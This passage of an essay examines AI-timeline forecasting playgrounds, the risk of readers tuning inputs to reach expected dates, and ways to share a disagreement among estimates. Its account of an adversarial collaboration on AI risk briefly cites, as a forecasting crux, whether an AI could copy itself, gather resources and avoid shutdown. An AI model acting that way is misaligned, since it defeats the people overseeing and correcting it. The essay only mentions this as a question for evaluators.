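Other participants saw the same numbers with labels about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. This time, the answers depended on politics. Partisans were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side, by about 25 percentage points among people with weak number skills and about 45 points among people with strong ones. Kahan argues that people with strong number skills do the harder calculation mainly when they dislike the answer the easy reading gives.

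If this were generally true, it would be bad news for playgrounds, whose users are mostly numerate. But Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the study in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* and did not find evidence that the bias grows with numeracy. They thought small effects might still exist in particular contexts. The replication deserves more weight than the original because it had more participants and its analysis was fixed in advance.

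The failed replication does not undermine Ditto and Lopez's finding. The replication concerns whether skill makes biased checking worse, and numerate people could still check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, to the same degree as everyone else. Neither study let people change the numbers. Kahan's participants had one table and one correct answer, so a biased reader could at worst misread it, whereas a playground user can reach a preferred date by changing the parameters, without misreading anything.

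### Looking for cruxes without a simulator

At best, a playground helps two people find the belief they really disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, looked for such beliefs by having people argue. Its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* covers 22 participants who worked together in April and May 2023. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the report.

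One group, experts worried about AI, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20%. The other, mostly superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most, such as whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

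Neither group moved much towards the other. The institute expected one of the best of these questions to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The participants had weeks and access to each other's arguments, which is far more time and information than someone has who spends ten minutes with a set of sliders.

An invented example shows why even a relevant question may do so little to close the gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20%, and would raise that to 25% if evaluators reported a bad finding or lower it to 15% if they didn't. The other stays near zero either way, so the gap will end up at about 25 or 15 points. If the worried person thinks both outcomes are equally likely, they expect the gap to stay at about 20 points. If the sceptic gives the bad finding only a 10% chance, they expect the gap to shrink to about 16. Each can expect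 the evidence to support their own view, so how good a crux the question seems depends partly on whose probabilities one uses.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. The gap is smaller partly because severe harm includes large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. But the smaller gap also suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how soon powerful AI would change the world, which is the question that AI forecasting models address.

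The evidence is limited because a few individuals can considerably shift a median of 22 participants, and because the groups disagreed about much besides dates, including how likely people are to keep control of powerful AI. The team's journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), has "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle. The participants had no common set of equations for comparing their beliefs. A shared model might have helped by providing one, but it might equally have narrowed the discussion to whatever the model contains.

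The institute required its cruxes to have answers by 2030, but playgrounds don't require this of their parameters. Nobody can test Kokotajlo's question about the training requirement, or measure the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Comparing settings can show two people that their disagreement comes from such a number. The 2024 study suggests that they should not expect evidence from the next few years to bring them much closer together.

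## Adjusting inputs to fit an expected answer: when it is sound and when it is not

It can be reasonable to change an input when a playground gives a date that a reader finds hard to believe. If the inputs and equations are right, the date is right too, so a reason to doubt the date is also a reason to doubt the inputs or the equations. Someone who calculates that a familiar two-hour drive will take nine hours rightly checks the distance and speed they used.

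Tom Davidson worked backwards from an expected answer in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He gave about a 20% chance to a takeoff of more than ten years, but he found it hard to get one from his model unless the training requirement was at least 10³⁸ FLOP, a hundred times his best guess. He could then compare that requirement with other evidence. Cotra's report has an anchor of about that size, so the requirement was possible but not likely. He kept 10³⁶ as his best guess.

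A reader who tunes the model also starts from an output they doubt, but they change whichever input produces the answer they expect. They treat that expectation as fixed, although it is an estimate and could be what is wrong.

### Sharing out a disagreement

A simplified version of the two-input example shows how much each estimate should move. The time until a milestone is

T = d × n

where d is the number of months a doubling takes and n is the number of doublings needed. With d = 4 and n = 7, T is 28 months. Suppose the reader also has a separate estimate of 56 months, based on how long earlier milestones took.

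The reader has to say how unsure they are of each number. Because the inputs multiply, this uncertainty is easiest to measure in powers of two, so that doubling and halving a number count as equally large changes. The reader's standard deviations are 0.5 for d, 1 for n and 1 for the separate estimate, and the three errors are independent. A change of one standard deviation takes d from 4 to 5.7 or 2.8, n from 7 to 14 or 3.5, and the separate estimate from 56 to 112 or 28.

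The gap between 28 and 56 is exactly one power of two. Let a be the amount by which the reader raises d, b the amount by which they raise n, and c the amount by which they lower the separate estimate, all in powers of two. The model and the estimate meet when

a + b + c = 1

Many combinations do this, and the most probable one is the best. On a bell curve, a value becomes less probable with the square of its distance from the centre, counted in standard deviations. The reader should therefore make this penalty as small as possible:

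(a / 0.5)² + b² + c² = 4a² + b² + c²

At the best split, moving a little of the correction from one number to another cannot lower the penalty, so a small further correction must raise it at the same rate for each number. The rates are 8a for d, 2b for n and 2c for the separate estimate. Setting these equal gives b = c = 4a, and since the three shares must add up to 1, a is 1/9 and b and c are 4/9 each.

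These are also the shares of the total variance, the variance being the square of the standard deviation. The variances are 0.25, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.25, so d accounts for a ninth of the total and takes a ninth of the gap. Multiplying by the matching powers of two gives

- d = 4 × 2^(1/9) ≈ 4.3 months
- n = 7 × 2^(4/9) ≈ 9.5 doublings
- separate estimate = 56 / 2^(4/9) ≈ 41 months

and 4.3 × 9.5 is also about 41. The reader ends up with a later date than the model first gave and an earlier one than they had expected.

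The tuner moves d alone to 8 and keeps 56. The table compares this with two other ways of keeping 56.

| What the reader does | d | n | Date both agree on | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the gap among all three | 4.3 | 9.5 | 41 months | 0.44 |
| Keeps 56, shares the gap between d and n | 4.6 | 12.2 | 56 months | 0.8 |
| Keeps 56, moves only n | 4 | 14 | 56 months | 1 |
| Keeps 56, moves only d | 8 | 7 | 56 months | 4 |

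Given the reader's stated uncertainty, the last row is about a sixth as probable as the first. They had given d only about a 2% chance of being 8 or more. Most of the extra penalty comes from moving the input they knew best, since keeping 56 was possible at a penalty of 0.8.

The gap also needed little explanation. Its standard deviation is 1.5 powers of two (the square root of 2.25), so a gap of at least one power of two would occur about half the time even if nobody had made a mistake.

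### When one number should take the whole correction

Adjusting only one input is sometimes sound. If the reader knew n and the separate estimate to within 0.1 powers of two, d would account for 93% of the gap and move to about 7.6, almost the tuner's value.

Adjusting inputs to fit an expected answer is most likely to be sound when that answer is a measurement. *GATE* suggests that researchers choose inputs that make the model match current spending on computing power. That is sound in principle, because actual spending is known with much more certainty than the model's inputs. In the first year, the model's planner spends roughly 100 times the real figure, and nearly all of that gap is error in the model.

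It is harder to decide which part of the model to change. Epoch AI says the mismatch arises because GATE calculates the best possible investment plan, which can differ greatly from what investors do. A reader could lower spending in the model by making chips much more expensive to add quickly, but that value would then reflect investors' caution instead of the actual expense of adding chips. It would also keep limiting chip production later, when investors might no longer be cautious.

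Doubts about the equations can enter the calculation as a fourth number. Suppose the reader thinks the formula could be off by one power of two. The total variance is then 3.25, so d takes 1/13 of the gap, and n, the equations and the separate estimate take 4/13 each. The inputs become 4.2 and 8.7, which give 37 months, while the reader's forecast is 45. These two results should still differ, because the reader's forecast includes a correction for errors in the formula. Lifland's adjustment from late 2030 to mid-2032 was partly of this kind. A reader who changes an input until the page shows 45 hides that correction inside the input.

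The calculation depends on three conditions, and playground users can easily break each of them.

The separate estimate must be independent of the model's. If the reader got 56 months from another model with the same inputs, the two estimates share their errors and comparing them adds little. Someone who set d to 8 to match an intuition of 56 months might feel surer when the model gives that figure, although it does so only because they chose d to produce it.

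The adjustment is also sound only if the reader uses their gut estimate once. Suppose their estimate is 56 months, and sharing the gap moves the model's answer to 41. If they repeat the calculation from the new inputs with the same estimate and the original uncertainties, the answer moves to 49 months, and a third round moves it to 53. Someone who makes a reasonable adjustment each time they return to the page can therefore end up nearly where the tuner did.

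Finally, readers have to set the uncertainties before they see the gap. Otherwise, a reader can decide afterward that d was always very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, move it to 6.3, and call that consistent.

Treating an input as equally uncertain in both directions is also a simplification. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that much of the evidence for Davidson's FLOP gap gives only lower bounds, which Davidson averaged as if they were estimates. Language-model tasks alone seemed to span more than four orders of magnitude, and tasks that AI learns by trial and error might add four more. If the reviewer is right, readers have better reason to widen the gap when the model's takeoff seems too short than to narrow it when the takeoff seems too long.

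The same reviewer wanted to check the model against something firmer than intuition. He suggested running it from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, though he noted that Davidson had probably already fitted some parameters to that period. He also suggested identifying the model's earliest surprising predictions, for around 2027, and waiting to see whether they came true. *GATE* mentions that a model that calculated interest rates could be tested before any automation happened, because those rates reflect what investors expect, but GATE does not calculate prices.

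### Four routes to tuning

Readers can tune a model without intending to, in at least four ways:

- They see the output while setting the input. Kokotajlo's recipe for takeoffspeeds.com gave nearly the same date as his earlier story, and he did not say whether he chose the values before looking.
- They check only surprising results, as Epoch AI's advice on GATE encourages.
- They change one input and leave a linked one alone, like someone who lowers the training requirement on takeoffspeeds.com but keeps the FLOP gap at its default.
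- They stop at the first match. A developer of the AI Futures Model reached an Automated Coder around 2040 by changing different sliders, and someone who stopped after the first would have credited the date to one belief.

The faulty copy of GATE that Claude Code built shows the danger of the second route. World output in the copy grew by 5–6% a year when AI did little work, by 3% when it did more, and by 5–6% again around full automation. Epoch AI says most economists would probably find this more plausible than the real model's explosive growth, although the dip in the middle should look odd even to them. An economist who checked only the results that seemed unbelievable would have looked for errors in the real model and might have accepted the faulty copy.

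Epoch AI says that GATE's add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable. A sceptic would turn on these add-ons to get slower growth, so the results a sceptic finds easiest to believe may come from settings where the search for the best plan is more likely to fail.

GATE's FLOP gap fraction and training requirement are also linked, but the link is easy to miss because it lies in the reasoning behind a default. Epoch AI set the fraction to 55% by supposing that AI would begin to automate much more work after about a decade of growth in computation, at 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. With the default training requirement, that threshold corresponds to a fraction of about 55%. A reader who accepts this argument but raises the requirement to 10⁴¹ FLOP needs a fraction of about 69% to keep the same threshold. A requirement of 10³³ FLOP would need a fraction of about 34%, which is below the range Epoch AI considered.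 The page shows 55% in every case, and leaving it there looks neutral, but a reader who changes only the requirement also moves the threshold.

### What the four tools offer

The tools differ in how much they help a reader avoid these mistakes. The table describes GATE's playground as it was in early 2026, when Epoch AI called it live. Later documentation of the model doesn't mention a playground. The AI Futures Model column describes the site released in December 2025. The project has since changed how it sets the compute requirement, but its home page still links to aifuturesmodel.com.

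| | Biological anchors spreadsheet | takeoffspeeds.com | GATE playground | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presets | Opens with Cotra's values | Yes, including a best-guess scenario | Median, 5th and 95th percentile of published estimates | Defaults close to Lifland's values |
| Point values or ranges | A distribution for the training requirement, single values for the trends | Single values; ranges only in ready-made Monte Carlo runs | Single values | Single values on the sliders; the authors' own runs use ranges |
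| Several authors' settings | Cotra's | Davidson's, with a conservative and an aggressive value for each input | Epoch AI's, based on published estimates | Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts on a separate page |
| Guidance on key inputs | Readers had to test, as Kokotajlo did | Inputs ranked by effect on takeoff length | Four named in the documentation | Five main sliders and a sensitivity analysis |
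| Warnings | Cotra asked people not to share charts in isolation | Impossible combinations removed, but only in the Monte Carlo runs | Outputs are conditional and the search can fail | The project advises against trusting any model completely |
| Changing the structure | Only by editing the formulas | Only by editing the public code | Three add-ons; the code is private | Checkboxes turn off parts of the model |

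The spreadsheet is the oldest and plainest of the four tools, and the only one that lets readers enter a distribution for the number they are least sure of. The newer tools have better charts, but they take a single value and return a single curve. In the newer tools, someone who thinks the training requirement could plausibly be anything from 10³⁰ to 10³⁸ FLOP has to pick one number, and the easiest to pick is one that gives a sensible date.

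Access to the code differs more between playgrounds than their web pages suggest. takeoffspeeds.com has a public repository, which let one critic change the automation thresholds that the playground keeps fixed. Epoch AI had shared GATE's code with only a handful of collaborators as of February 2026, so readers who doubted an equation could test it only if one of the three add-ons covered it.

Many of the warnings do not appear with the charts. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general pattern of automation and considers its quantitative predictions much less reliable, but a reader who goes straight to the graphs sees the numbers without that warning. Epoch AI also warns in the documentation that the model probably predicts poorly near and after full automation. For example, the model stops allocating computation to training once AI can do every task, because further training has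 no value in the model.

The four playgrounds could borrow a feature from the AI Futures Project's home page. The page shows the team's own probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering, and it can import a forecast from a file and draw it as a new curve. Comparing whole curves shows how unsure each person is, which comparing two slider settings cannot show.

### Writing the inputs down first

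The simplest remedy is for readers to write down their inputs, and how unsure they are of each, before seeing any output. In experiments with charts, people learned more when they predicted the data first, but those experiments did not test whether predicting first stops people from tuning a forecast.

A comparison that used Epoch AI's earlier Direct Approach model comes closest. This interactive model, released in May 2023, resembles Cotra's but estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws describe how AI performance improves with more computation. The user enters some inputs as ranges, such as an 80% interval for the yearly growth in spending. The tool then draws values at random and returns the probability of transformative AI by each year.

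Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tool with forecasts that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had made in a tournament about catastrophic risks. The forecasters finished by the end of October 2022, half a year before the tool existed, so none of them could have chosen an input to get a particular date from it. The inputs in the table replaced Epoch AI's defaults, and the other defaults stayed the same. The forecasters' ranges were 90% intervals, so they are not exactly comparable with the tool's.

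| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Current cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Tool's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Tool's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
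| Group's own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The difference in spending growth contributed most to the gap between the dates, followed closely by the difference in algorithms. The last two rows are more striking because, with the superforecasters' own inputs, the tool gave a probability 14 times as high as the one they gave when asked directly. Both probabilities use the same definition of transformative AI, a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak.

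A superforecaster who saw these two numbers would face the problem from the worked example. If they trusted the tool and their direct answer equally, and split the difference in the odds, they would get about 17%. They could reasonably trust the tool less, because the training requirement and the equations were Epoch AI's and the forecasters might have rejected both. Their direct answers were not very precise either. Earlier in the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15% by 2100 was 2.75%, lower than the answer they later gave for 2070. But that inconsistency is tiny compared with the gap between the tool's number and their direct answer.

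Inputs chosen before seeing the result can still be wrong. The superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress only went up to 1.6 times a year, and Epoch AI later measured about 3. But a reader can learn from that error, because the forecasters recorded what they believed. If they had instead raised the training requirement until the tool gave 4%, the page would have hidden their disagreement with the tool.

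### Ranges, and settings that give the same answer

Letting readers enter ranges would reduce their temptation to tune the inputs. In the worked example, a page with single values shows 28 months, which seems to contradict the reader's 56. A page that accounted for the reader's uncertainty about d and n would show a one-standard-deviation range of 13 to 61 months, which includes 56, so the reader would see no conflict to fix.

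Ranges also have drawbacks. The Direct Approach tool draws new values each time someone runs it, so the date changes slightly even with the same inputs, and a reader could keep rerunning it until it gave a date they liked. Hadshar reports averages of five runs for this reason. Three of about 50 runs gave a median after 2100, decades away from the others, and the team left them out after Epoch AI agreed that they were probably a glitch. Leaving them out was probably right, but nobody would have noticed a glitch that moved the date by three years.

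Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, found the Direct Approach hard to grasp intuitively even though it came with an interactive model and a program that readers could run. The group wrote its own step-by-step explanation.

A page could also show every setting that leads to the reader's preferred date. For two inputs this is a curve, n = 56 / d, which runs from 14 doublings at 4 months each to 7 doublings at 8 months each. No chart can show this for the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, but the page could instead list the value each input would need to reach the date alone, and how far that value is from its default. For 56 months, the list would show that n has to move by one standard deviation or d by two, which would have warned the tuner.

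The second substitute uses a Monte Carlo run of 10,000 draws. The program keeps only the draws that land near the reader's date and shows how their inputs differ from the rest. In the worked example, the typical draw that lands on 56 months has d = 4.6 and n = 12.2, as in the second row of the penalty table. The reviewer of Davidson's report asked for something similar, the correlation between each input and the results across all the simulations. With the reader's uncertainties, T (measured in powers of two) has a correlation of 0.45 with d and 0.89 with n, so most of the uncertainty about the date comes from n. Both substitutes depend on ranges that someone chose, but they make it harder to stop at the first set of inputs that gives the expected answer.

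Researchers who analyse data have a similar problem, because several defensible analyses of one dataset can give different answers and a paper usually reports only one. Dragicevic and colleagues (2019) proposed "explorable multiverse analyses", papers in which readers can switch between alternative analyses and watch the numbers and charts change, to show how much a conclusion depends on which analysis the researchers chose. They presented five worked examples and described the design options, but did not run an experiment on whether the format helps readers judge research more accurately.

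A playground that applied this idea would give equal standing to a few defended settings, such as Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, and let readers switch between them instead of starting from one default. It would also let readers switch between models with different equations, such as the April 2025 model, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's, which would show differences that no slider on any one of them can produce. But readers could still prefer whichever version agreed with them, and the designer would still choose which versions to include.

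### Keeping a record

A log of changes lets readers judge adjustments afterward. The AI Futures Project compiled one manually when it first updated its own forecasts, listing the reasons the dates moved. A reader who thinks one reason is poor can object to it specifically.

A playground could automatically log each setting a user tries and attach the log to any chart they share. Two identical charts deserve different amounts of trust if one is labeled "setting 1 of 1" and the other "setting 34 of 34". The log would not show why somebody stopped at the 34th setting. They might have been correcting mistakes, and a careful person testing the program for errors could easily have a longer log than someone who tunes the inputs and gets the answer they want on the third try. People could also hide their search by opening a new window.

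Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on playground users. The Direct Approach comparison shows that forecasts made in advance can expose a disagreement, but the forecasters never used the tool, and no second group chose its inputs while watching the date. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking everyone for a date first, letting half of them see the output while setting the inputs, and measuring how much closer that half's results come to their original dates than the other half's do.

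### The case for leaving readers alone

Requiring readers to commit to their inputs would prevent some of the most useful things people have done with these models. The Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the developer tested his prediction about takeoff. Both entered values they did not believe, to see how the model would behave.

Trying odd settings also finds mistakes in the program. When Epoch AI considered whether an AI could rebuild the GATE playground, it expected some errors to be so well hidden that many people would have to try different things on the site to find them. Playing with the settings may also be the quickest way for a newcomer to start learning the subject, as the experience of Davidson's reviewer suggests.

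*GATE*, the announcement of that model, says the model is meant to make assumptions explicit so that the debate can be more transparent. A reader who moves sliders to see which beliefs would produce slow growth serves that purpose, even though they start from the answer. So does someone who follows Kokotajlo's suggestion and adjusts the inputs to match their intuitions.

Exploring and forecasting need different rules, and a tool can offer both. In the ordinary view, readers could change anything. A separate button would start a forecast by hiding the charts and asking readers for their own expected date and a range for each main input. The page would show the result next to that date only after they had answered. If the two differed, the page could suggest how to divide the gap among the inputs and the estimate, as in the worked example. Readers could overrule the suggestion, and the shared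 chart would show that they had.
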